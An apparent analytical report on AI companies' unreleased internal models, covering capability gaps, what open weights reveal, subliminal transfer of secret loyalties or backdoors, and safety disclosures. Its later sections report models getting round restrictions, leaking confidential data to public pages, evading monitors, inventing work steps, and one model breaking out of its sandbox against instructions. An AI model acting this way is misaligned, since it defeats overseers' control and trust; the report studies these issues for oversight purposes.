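An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Neither spokesperson confirmed or denied that the internal models are far ahead.

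Two dozen sources is a lot for a story based on anonymous accounts, and the mathematics results fit what they said. But Mills gives no test scores to show how large a difference "far more powerful" describes. Alarmed employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter than colleagues who think the lead is ordinary. The report is good evidence that both companies' internal models were substantially ahead of released ones in November 2026, but poor evidence of how far ahead they were. Forethought's coup scenarios roughly assume models that far surpass people in virtually every field, and Mills's sources did not claim that any model had yet done so.

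The proposal to stop public releases matters more to the risk of a power grab than any single model does. Exclusive access is now a side effect of the release schedule and ends when a model goes on sale. The proposal would make it company policy, adopted for safety reasons by people who don't want to seize power. Mills describes a variant in which outsiders would get products for business, science and mathematics while the most capable models stayed inside the company. Researchers warned that testing and using such models internally would still be risky, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*.

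### From open models to internal ones

Someone who has only open-weight models is behind the developers of closed models for two reasons. The best open model trails the best closed product, and that product trails whatever its developer uses internally.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which no model had been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations. On average, open models were four months behind. The lag rises to six months if the open model's best-estimate score must be higher than the older model's.

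For the internal lead, the 3.5 months between staff getting Mythos Preview and the public getting Fable 5 is the best recent figure. Added to Epoch's four months, it puts users of open models 7.5 months behind. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or by about 15 a year since April 2024 in another analysis by Epoch AI. The calculation is then:

- 7.5 ÷ 12 × 14 = 8.8 points
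- 7.5 ÷ 12 × 15 = 9.4 points

Nine points is slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released seven months apart.

The estimate based on a four-month gap is probably too low. At 14 to 15 points a year, four months comes to only about 5 points, but Epoch also measured the open-model gap directly in points and found an average of 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Most of the discrepancy arises because the four-month figure resolves statistical uncertainty in open models' favor. The stricter six-month figure converts to 7 or 7.5 points, close to what Epoch measured. A better estimate therefore starts from the 8 points and adds about 4 for the internal lead. The total of 12 is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which came out ten months apart.

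The result depends heavily on which internal lead one adds. Buck and Anders give a shorter figure than the Mythos case. They guessed that the private information that comes with a job at a frontier company is as useful as a crystal ball that sees 2.5 months into the future. This figure covers information about safety methods and company politics as well as model capabilities, and it excludes the benefit of using the newest models, so it is only a rough proxy for a lead in capability.

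| Internal lead | Total delay with a four-month open lag | Delay converted to ECI points | Measured 8 points plus internal lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months (insiders' information) | 6.5 months | 7.6–8.1 | 10.9–11.1 |
| 3.5 months (Mythos Preview to Fable 5) | 7.5 months | 8.8–9.4 | 12.1–12.4 |
| 7 months (GPT-4) | 11 months | 12.8–13.8 | 16.2–16.8 |
| 10 months (o1) | 14 months | 16.3–17.5 | 19.7–20.5 |

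The narrow ranges reflect only the choice between 14 and 15 points a year, and the real uncertainty is several points wider. The calculation also assumes that the company with the best internal model sells the best product. If a company's products are behind the best on the market, part of its internal lead only makes up that gap.

The gap between open and closed models varies with the date and the subject. Using a different index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, although Claude Fable 5 was by then well ahead of both. In July the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, about 5 points below Fable 5. Open models trail by more in cybersecurity, where a lead would be especially useful to plotters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that lag at six to seven months in October 2026. Adding the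 same internal lead as before, a defender who relied on open models would be about ten months behind the internal ones.

Epoch thinks its general estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public tests. Epoch also notes that leading companies don't always release their best models, which the internal lead is meant to account for.

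### The same delay at a faster pace

An internal model's lead in points equals its lead in months multiplied by the rate of progress. Before April 2024, the best models gained about 8 points a year on Epoch's index, so a four-month release delay meant a lead of less than 3 points. At 15 points a year, the same delay means a lead of 5 points, so the lead can grow even if no company changes its release schedule.

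A company's lead over its public releases could also grow much larger without longer delays if its internal progress sped up. If the company used its own models to double its rate of progress, to 28 or 30 points a year, the 3.5-month lead would grow from about 4 points to between 8 and 9. Davidson's scenario of three years' progress in four months would produce 42 to 45 points, more than the 36 points between the original GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. That scenario is speculative, and the index shouldn't be trusted that far beyond the models it was built on.

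Buck and Anders think that developers of open models probably rely a good deal on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They can buy the outputs of a released model, but they can't distil one that a company keeps internal. If the leading companies released less, open models might therefore fall further behind the internal frontier, and both gaps in the estimate would widen at the same time.

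### Why companies release quickly, and why they might stop

Competition is the main reason to expect a short lead. A model earns no customer revenue until it is released, and a rival may release something better in the meantime. Buck and Anders doubt that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4, and they think companies now tend to release models fairly soon after training and testing them. OpenAI's recent record supports this, with new highs on Epoch's index on 11 December 2025 and on 5 February, 5 March and 23 April 2026. A company could release models at that pace and still keep a stronger one back, but it would give up revenue by doing so.

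Buck and Anders expect this pressure to weaken if one company pulls well ahead, for instance because its models speed up its research. That company could then sell a product just good enough to beat its rivals and keep the best model for its own work.

Safety concerns are already causing longer delays. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although both companies were competing hard for customers. Security measures don't necessarily lengthen the internal lead, which grows only when a company holds a model back after its own staff have begun to use it. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to improve security, but a delay at that stage makes staff wait as well as customers.

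The cost of running a model can also keep it from wide release. Nesov, a commentator on an AI forum, argued that the largest models need servers with a lot of shared memory. Nvidia's newer systems have 14 to 20 terabytes of it, compared with 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes in the older ones. While the newer systems are scarce, a company can offer a very large model only at a high price or with tight limits on use. Its staff are far fewer than its customers, so they could still use a model that the company couldn't afford to serve to everyone. Nesov expected enough of the new hardware to be running by mid to late 2026, so this constraint may matter less now than when he wrote.

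As long as several companies remain close together, competition will probably keep most internal models' general lead over released ones to a few months. Companies apply safety holds more selectively, to the models they consider most dangerous. Mythos Preview stayed off the market because it was so good at finding ways into other people's computers, one of the abilities plotters would most want to have to themselves.

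## What can released weights show about a model that stays hidden?

Outsiders may learn something about a company's internal model from weights the company has already published, even if the published model is small or months behind the internal one. Developers reuse a lot of their own work. A new model may have the same vocabulary as the last one, learn from much of the same text, or start from the same partly trained network. How much the weights reveal depends on how closely the two models are related, which the company can usually keep secret too.

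### An older or smaller model

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model published in August 2025, is a good test case because the company keeps its leading models closed. Anyone who downloads it can work out its architecture, which OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also describes. The network has 36 layers and 117 billion parameters, or weights. Each layer contains 128 sub-networks called experts. The model uses only four of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), so about 5.1 billion parameters are active at a time.

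An internal model could have a very different number of layers or experts. The released model's design mainly shows which techniques OpenAI had mastered by mid-2025, and most of these were already in the research literature.

The figures allow a more interesting guess about how OpenAI trains its models. The company writes only that gpt-oss learned from "trillions of tokens", but it also reports that training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens. If each chip can do 2 × 10^15 calculations a second at most, and runs at 40% of that speed, then:

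- Total calculations: 2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10^24
- Tokens: 6 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 5.1 × 10^9) ≈ 2 × 10^14, or 200 trillion

If OpenAI used more precise arithmetic, which runs at half the speed, the estimate is about 100 trillion tokens. It would be lower still if some of the hours went on post-training, and many of the tokens may be repeats. Still, OpenAI could evidently train a small model on far more text than "trillions" suggests, and it could presumably do the same for a model it didn't release. But the number of hours comes from the model card, so outsiders couldn't have done this calculation if OpenAI had published the weights without any documentation.

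A published model also shows that its developer can build something at least that good. On a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3%, compared with 85.2% for o4-mini and 88.8% for o3. OpenAI was already selling access to both of those models, so anyone with an account could establish a higher minimum for its abilities than the gpt-oss weights did. Neither method shows the upper limit of those abilities, which is what someone worried about a hidden model most needs to know.

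Old weights can be more capable than a simple test suggests, however. *Model Panic*, an article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got results comparable to Claude Mythos Preview's within weeks of Anthropic restricting that model to selected partners. They tested the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel, though they had the advantage of knowing that there were flaws to find. Still, their work suggests outsiders should judge a company's likely abilities by what its old models can do with good tools and plenty of computing power, rather than by how they perform in a chat window.

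### Shared vocabulary and training data

OpenAI says its open-weight model gpt-oss has several things in common with its closed models. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters to remove dangerous biological and other weapons-related material from the training data. It also used methods similar to those for o3 to train gpt-oss to reason, and says the resulting personality is similar to that of its own products.

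In September 2025 an outside researcher used the shared tokenizer to learn about the training data of GPT-5, whose weights OpenAI has never published. He began with "glitch tokens", which make a model behave oddly. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), these arise when a phrase is common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the model. The phrase gets its own token, but the model hardly learns what it means.

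The weights of gpt-oss contain a row of numbers for each of about 200,000 tokens. A researcher ranked the rows by size and found that some of the largest belonged to Chinese phrases from adult and gambling websites. He then asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens, four times each. Because each phrase is a single token, a model can't work out its meaning from the characters, so a correct translation suggests that the phrase was in the model's training data. GPT-5 translated some phrases correctly all four times and never got others right.

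This is good evidence that GPT-5's training data contained some of these phrases, though not of where OpenAI got them. The models did better on phrases that appear more often on the code-sharing site GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.448). That could be because OpenAI got the phrases from GitHub, or because phrases that are common on GitHub are common everywhere.

The researcher used the gpt-oss weights to find strange phrases, then asked GPT-5 about them to see whether it recognized them. He could do this because GPT-5 was open to anyone. If it had been an internal-only model, he would have had the list of phrases but no way to test them.

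The rows also hint at training methods, but these hints are hard to interpret. Among English tokens, some of the largest rows belong to words such as "code", "logic" and "thereby". That might mean OpenAI finished by training the model on programming problems, or only that training makes larger changes to words that matter for reasoning.

Researchers can recover some post-training data more directly. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) showed that open models can reproduce significant amounts of the data used to train them to reason, follow instructions and behave safely. Much of the output paraphrased the originals, so a search for near-identical text would have found at most about a tenth of it. When researchers trained a base model, which has only been through pre-training, on the recovered data, it gained a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

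If a company trained its internal model on the same material as its released one, outsiders could use the released weights to recover some of what both models learned. They wouldn't know what the company had added to the internal model's training or left out of it. For example, a company leaves out refusals when it trains a helpful-only model.

Outsiders would also need to know that the hidden model was related to the released one. They know this for gpt-oss because OpenAI disclosed it. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, because this would help outsiders infer what safety training the internal model probably had. So even the best inferences from a released model depend on information the company volunteers.

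### Traits that pass between related models

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger connection between related models, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about owls, but it often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

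*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation. When teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs tends to push its weights in the teacher's direction, whatever those outputs are about. This holds only under certain conditions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments the effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B.

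This matters for hidden models because companies train some models on the outputs of others. Suppose a company uses an internal model with a secret loyalty to write training data for a smaller model with the same base, then publishes the smaller model's weights. Part of the loyalty might pass into those weights, even if staff had checked the data and found nothing suspicious. Outsiders who examined the smaller model might then find signs of a problem in the internal one.

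How likely a preference is to pass from a teacher model to its student depends first on how closely the two are related. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students and counted how many preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every student in a comparison group did. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students met this test, and the probability of naming the animal in those runs typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two had the same starting weights but had read their pre-training text in a different order, the figures were 47% and 6 points. When their starting weights also differed, the figures were 19% and less than one point. There was some transfer between different model families, but it was weak. The main Pythia models are hundreds of times smaller than gpt-oss-120b, so these results may not apply to commercial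 models.

The effect also depends on training choices that outsiders wouldn't know. Feng and colleagues trained students on about 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats. When training could change all the weights, the students named the cat 3% of the time. When it could change only a very small add-on (a low-rank adapter), they named it 87% of the time. Nief and colleagues had concluded that such adapters were the whole cause. Feng and colleagues dispute this, because penalties that restrict the change in other ways also strengthen the effect, as does more data. Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small model without any adapter. It seems to be real but easy to miss. Nief and colleagues found that one set of students named the wolf 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time without it. The untrained model named it 9% of the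 time.

A secret loyalty is also much more complicated than a favourite animal. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the ordinary method failed to transmit the statement "AI is superior to humans", and even simple preferences passed to a meaningful degree in only one of four models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for some animals, including raccoons and giraffes, didn't transfer at all. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which backdoors passed from teacher to student, so a crude form of disloyalty might transfer.

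Even a successful transfer may not reveal the teacher's attitude to a topic. Amjith and colleagues trained some students on numbers from a teacher that loved cats and others on numbers from a teacher that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, the first group named the cat in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The students had mostly picked up the topic and not the attitude, though attitude did make a large difference when the topic was the colour crimson. If outsiders found that a published model was oddly preoccupied with a politician, they would have reason to investigate, but they couldn't safely conclude that a hidden model was working for him.

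### The newest model itself

In the last case, which is the most favourable to open release, the company publishes the same weights its staff are using. Outsiders could then determine the exact architecture, test the model for as long as they liked and study its internal workings. They could also remove its refusals and see what it can do without them. With enough chips, they could get close to measuring its real ability instead of only a lower bound.

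They would also have better ways to look for hidden traits. Amjith and colleagues subtracted a base model's weights from a student's and translated the difference into words that the change made more likely. This identified the trait of nearly every student, including traits that didn't show up in a student's behaviour when the researchers used it to help generate images. But the method requires the base model as well as the finished one, so it would be impossible if a company published only the finished weights. The students had also learned single concepts, such as an animal or a colour, through a small adapter. A commercial model goes through far more training after the base stage, which would make one suspicious change harder to pick out.

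Outsiders still wouldn't have a list of the training data. Landay told Stanford HAI that without the data, researchers can't properly study how it shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly the model represents different groups. Outsiders could recover fragments of the data, as with gpt-oss, but they couldn't prove that particular material was never in it.

Outside researchers would also have to take the company's word that the published file was the model its staff used. They could check this for a public product by sending the same questions to the company's server and to their own copy and comparing the answers, but they can't query a model that runs only inside the company.

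### What a weights file leaves out

Weights are a snapshot of a model at the time they were saved. If the developer trains the model further, the published copy does not change. The developer can also keep variants private. To find out how much harm an attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained internal versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and did not release them. It had a good reason and disclosed what it had done, but the public still did not have every version of this open-weight model.

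Most of what a power grab would involve isn't in the weights of any version. Someone supplies the system prompt separately when the model runs, and other software controls which tools and files the model can reach. The number of copies depends on how many chips the company assigns to them, and the users' names and the tasks they set are in the company's logs, if it keeps any. Even an expert who understood the weights perfectly would have to ask the company for this information. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report several facts of this kind, such as what share of internal computing goes to internal models, whether these typically run without human steering for seconds or for days, and roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are.

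| What outsiders want to know | From an older or smaller model | From a model with the same base or training data | From the newest model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Techniques the developer has used before | Probably similar, if the two really are related | Exact |
| Training data | Hints about older data | Some of the shared material | Fragments, but no full list |
| Training methods | Rough estimates, with help from documentation | Likely overlap | Better clues, still incomplete |
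| Behaviour | Weak guide | Fair guide to shared habits, poor guide to anything added since | Outsiders can test it directly |
| Capability | A low floor | A higher floor, but no ceiling | Close to the real level, given enough chips |
| Later training | Nothing | Faint traces at most, if it learned from the later model's outputs | Nothing |
| Private variants | Nothing | Faint traces at most, if it learned from a variant's outputs | Nothing |
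| Instructions given to the model | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Tools and permissions | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Number of copies running | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who uses it, and for what | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### Why a clean released model is weak evidence

The developer also chooses which model outsiders get to examine. If two models come from the same base and one has no secret loyalties, it seems natural to worry less about the other. But this is less reassuring if the developer could have picked the clean one on purpose.

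Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's internal model has a secret loyalty. (The numbers here are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.) The company publishes a related model, and outside auditors examine it. If the published model has the loyalty, they have an 80% chance of finding it, and they never raise a false alarm. The auditors find nothing.

First imagine that the loyalty got into the shared base, and nobody took care to keep it out of the published model. If the internal model is disloyal, the published one has a 90% chance of being disloyal too. The probability that the auditors find nothing, given a disloyal internal model, is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the internal model is disloyal after a clean result is:

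(0.1 × 0.28) ÷ (0.1 × 0.28 + 0.9 × 1) = 3.0%

The audit has cut the risk from 10% to 3%, which is well worth having. Now imagine that the plotters were careful. They added the loyalty only to the internal version, after the two models had separated, and there is just a 5% chance that it got into the published one anyway. A disloyal company would then pass the audit with probability 1 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the result is:

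(0.1 × 0.96) ÷ (0.1 × 0.96 + 0.9 × 1) = 9.6%

Outsiders have learned almost nothing from the audit. Even auditors who could find every loyalty in the published model would lower the figure only to 9.5%, because that model probably has none. To learn more, they would have to examine a different model. Finding a loyalty in the published weights would be much more informative, because it would give outsiders strong reason to suspect every other model from the same company.

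Outsiders usually won't know which of these two situations they are in. But people clever enough to plant a secret loyalty would probably also keep it out of a file that anyone can download, so the second calculation seems to fit a deliberate plot better. The first fits accidents better, such as a fault in the training data that the company hasn't noticed. Open release is therefore more useful for finding a developer's mistakes than for exposing a secret loyalty.

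Honest companies also select which models to release. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested whether attackers could train it to reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking, and concluded that they could not. This was a sensible test because a release can't be undone. But a model that did reach that level would be more useful to people plotting a power grab and less likely to be released. So the more carefully a company chooses what to publish, the less its open models resemble the ones that would matter most in a power grab.

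### Should companies publish their newest weights?

Supporters of open weights can reply that if old models are poor evidence about new ones, companies should publish the new ones. Brooks has argued against keeping open models behind the frontier. The signatories of Microsoft's letter didn't go that far, but they wrote that defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities" to those of attackers.

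Publishing the newest weights would remove much of the selection problem, since auditors could test the actual model instead of a related one. It would also end the developer's exclusive access to that model, which might do more to prevent a power grab than any audit. But outsiders still wouldn't see how the developer's staff used the model, and its successor might already be running internally. If the developer published weights only when a model was ready for sale, it would keep its current internal lead. To remove that lead, it would have to publish weights as soon as its own staff began to use them, probably before it had finished its safety tests.

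The strongest objection to releasing weights is that it can't be undone. In the reply that Anthropic published to Microsoft's letter, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he raised this objection to releasing powerful ones, and added that it is very hard to build in safeguards or monitor use. He was especially worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. He rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

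OpenAI's position is less clear. The gpt-oss model card gave the same reason for caution, that attackers could strip out a model's refusals and the company could neither add new protections nor revoke access. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness", and the company wanted a national framework for evaluating new models. In late July, OpenAI and Google signed Microsoft's letter. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model on which all three still depend. OpenAI therefore objects to losing control of models it considers dangerous, not to open weights in general, and it keeps its most capable models closed.

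Nvidia answered that the dangers of misuse "are not unique to open systems", as quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). An incident in July supports this. OpenAI's closed models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. But Hugging Face knew whom to hold responsible, which Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, cites as an advantage of large, identifiable developers. If someone had done the same with an altered copy of a downloaded model, Hugging Face might never have found out who did it.

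R Street objects that restricting one model doesn't stop people from getting the same ability elsewhere, as Vidoc and Aisle showed. It also points to the US Commerce Department's order in June, which forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide for 18 days over fears about hacking. The order shows why people worried about misuse would want a model to be withdrawable, but also why people worried about concentrated power would object, since one decision can take the best AI away from everyone outside the company. If insiders kept their access during such a shutdown, they would have the model to themselves. Nobody could take a model away like this if its weights had been published.

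Critics also doubt the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who warn of regulatory capture. They argue that rules Anthropic and OpenAI support in the name of safety would make it harder for competitors to release models. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, thinks the two companies' finances easily explain their opposition, because free models undermine their enormous valuations.

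He is equally suspicious of those who support open models. He suggests that Nvidia has a defensive reason to support them, because it would benefit if none of its customers grew large enough to design its own chips. Academics like him depend on open models for their research. Forlini (2026) adds in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer.

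These interests are a good reason to distrust either side's forecasts about who would benefit from open weights. They don't affect the point about permanence, which the signatories of Microsoft's letter accept even though it is inconvenient for them. Anthropic's position isn't purely self-serving either, since Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese models that compete with his own. But he wants the tests to take place before release, so his proposal wouldn't cover a model that a company never released. In the same article he warns that the most dangerous model "may be one that is trained in secret" for an authoritarian government. What anyone else publishes would make no difference in that case, or if an American company trained a model in secret for its own leaders.

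## What do AI companies say about their internal models?

AI companies usually tell the public about a model when they release it, mainly through a system card that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Large developers also publish safety frameworks, which are standing policies on which dangers they will test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. Companies largely decide what goes into these documents, although some laws now refer to them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also described several models that the public couldn't use, sometimes in unflattering detail.

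### What the safety frameworks cover

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that covers only releases would miss the months when staff already have a model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said outside testers finished testing for scheming, hacking and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) before broad internal use began, while another said its outside testers finished afterwards.

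OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous field until it has reduced the risk enough. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The Critical rule led to a public warning in August 2026, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. The first customers got Astra about two weeks later. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties such as those in the EU's AI Act, while the older *Preparedness Framework* still covers the company's own standards, which can go further than the law.

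On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described internal deployment as a separate stage between research, when models run in sandboxes (isolated test environments), and external deployment. At this stage, OpenAI promises to test a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and to monitor it closely. Infobae reports that OpenAI now also demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training and holds models back when it needs more time. According to Exame (2026), the company gave its training pauses and the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra as examples. It was still selling new models, and had released two versions of GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

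OpenAI can let staff use a model that it considers unfit for customers. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Axadle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* reports that she wanted development to be safe inside the company too, but added that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". A lower bar for staff is defensible, but it means they may still have access to a model that OpenAI has shelved.

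Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to publish regular reports that assess the overall risk from its models and the measures it takes against that risk. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must also publish an explanation of how the new model changes the assessment. A risk report has to cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

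The version of the policy that introduced these rules took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The most capable model in the company's latest risk report was Claude Opus 4.6, so for the next six weeks staff were using a more powerful model that the report didn't discuss. Anthropic covered the new model on 7 April, when it published the system card and a separate update on alignment risk. Anthropic notes in the card that its policy did not require it to keep the model off general sale.

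Charnock and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI report scores on tests of AI research skill when they release a leading model. Because these scores are published with the model, they reveal an internal lead only in retrospect. The detailed accounts of internal models in 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so they can't be used to judge whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI disclose more or less.

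### Anthropic's 24-hour check

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic worried about what a misaligned version could do to the company's systems. Anthropic therefore held back the first usable version for 24 hours. During that time, only a small group could test it, and nobody could use it in tools that let it act on its own.

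Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from inside the company and checked whether the model deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They also tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders reviewed the results before lifting the block.

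The testers found no sign of coherent hidden goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of obeying it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes invented steps in its work.

The check missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic discovered only by later monitoring how staff used the model. The company gives several reasons. Its automated testing tool was poor at simulating very long tasks, and the worst behaviour was so rare that finding it would have taken many attempts. A small test group couldn't reproduce the variety of work the model would meet across the company, and the testers had only a day, so they concentrated on blatant failures. Anthropic calls the exercise coarse but worthwhile,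 and plans to repeat it.

Monitoring of internal use found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. It found clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data transfers each in fewer than 0.0002%. In these transfers, the model put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could reach, to show it to employees. A company that uses a model heavily can produce a million responses quickly. At these upper limits, a million responses would include 100 attempts to get round restrictions and two data transfers.

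In a passage reproduced in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic says it found the model so reliable that staff often gave it greater permissions than earlier models and checked on it less often. Most test scores in the card describe the final version, but nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out. Staff therefore worked for weeks with versions that behaved worse than the one the card mostly measures.

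Anthropic designed, ran and graded nearly all of these tests itself. It also reported several results that a company interested only in publicity would have left out, which makes the rest of its account more credible. Publication also allows corrections. Three days after the alignment risk update appeared, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. This is a substantial qualification because the company relies on that system as a safeguard for internal use.

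### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. Two months later the public learned that OpenAI had temporarily cut off its own staff's access to the model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, explained that the model could work by itself for very long periods, and that this persistence had caused problems the company's usual tests hadn't predicted.

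In one incident, OpenAI's model found a better method during a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the competition's rules called for a public post on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. In another test, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted and worked around a safeguard after being blocked.

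OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. Its older safeguards had mostly checked one action at a time, so a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to a result nobody would have approved. The company built a monitor that reviews the whole series and can halt the session.

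OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company doesn't give rates or a total number of incidents, so nobody can compare the results with Anthropic's. It also admits that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour. Staff had regained limited access to the model several weeks before OpenAI published the post.

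An OpenAI employee known as roon thought it a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular system even though this set back its own research. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the pause and the company's candour but doubted the remedy. He argued that if a model will break restrictions whenever that helps it finish a task, catching individual escapes only postpones the problem until the model gets better at escaping. OpenAI tried to change the model's behaviour as well as monitor it, so his criticism doesn't cover everything the company did. But the only evidence that the changes worked is the company's own report of the small replay and a few weeks of use.

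### Putting numbers on internal progress

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August, with people still supervising the work. Anthropic made these ratings itself, using its own models.

The index probably has the direction right, because other evidence from inside the companies supports it. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which staff who used Mythos Preview reported that it made them four times as productive on average. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used for writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. But to check the 26%, an outsider would need to see the underlying work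 and rate it independently.

Anthropic is unsure how close it is to automating research. Its policy sets a threshold at which AI compresses two years of progress into one. In April Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached this threshold, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many objective tests, so the company had to rely more on noisy trends and its staff's opinions of the model.

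OpenAI has offered a different measure, which is how well its models predict text after pre-training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on this, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, on 22 November. A model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI measures this on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training.

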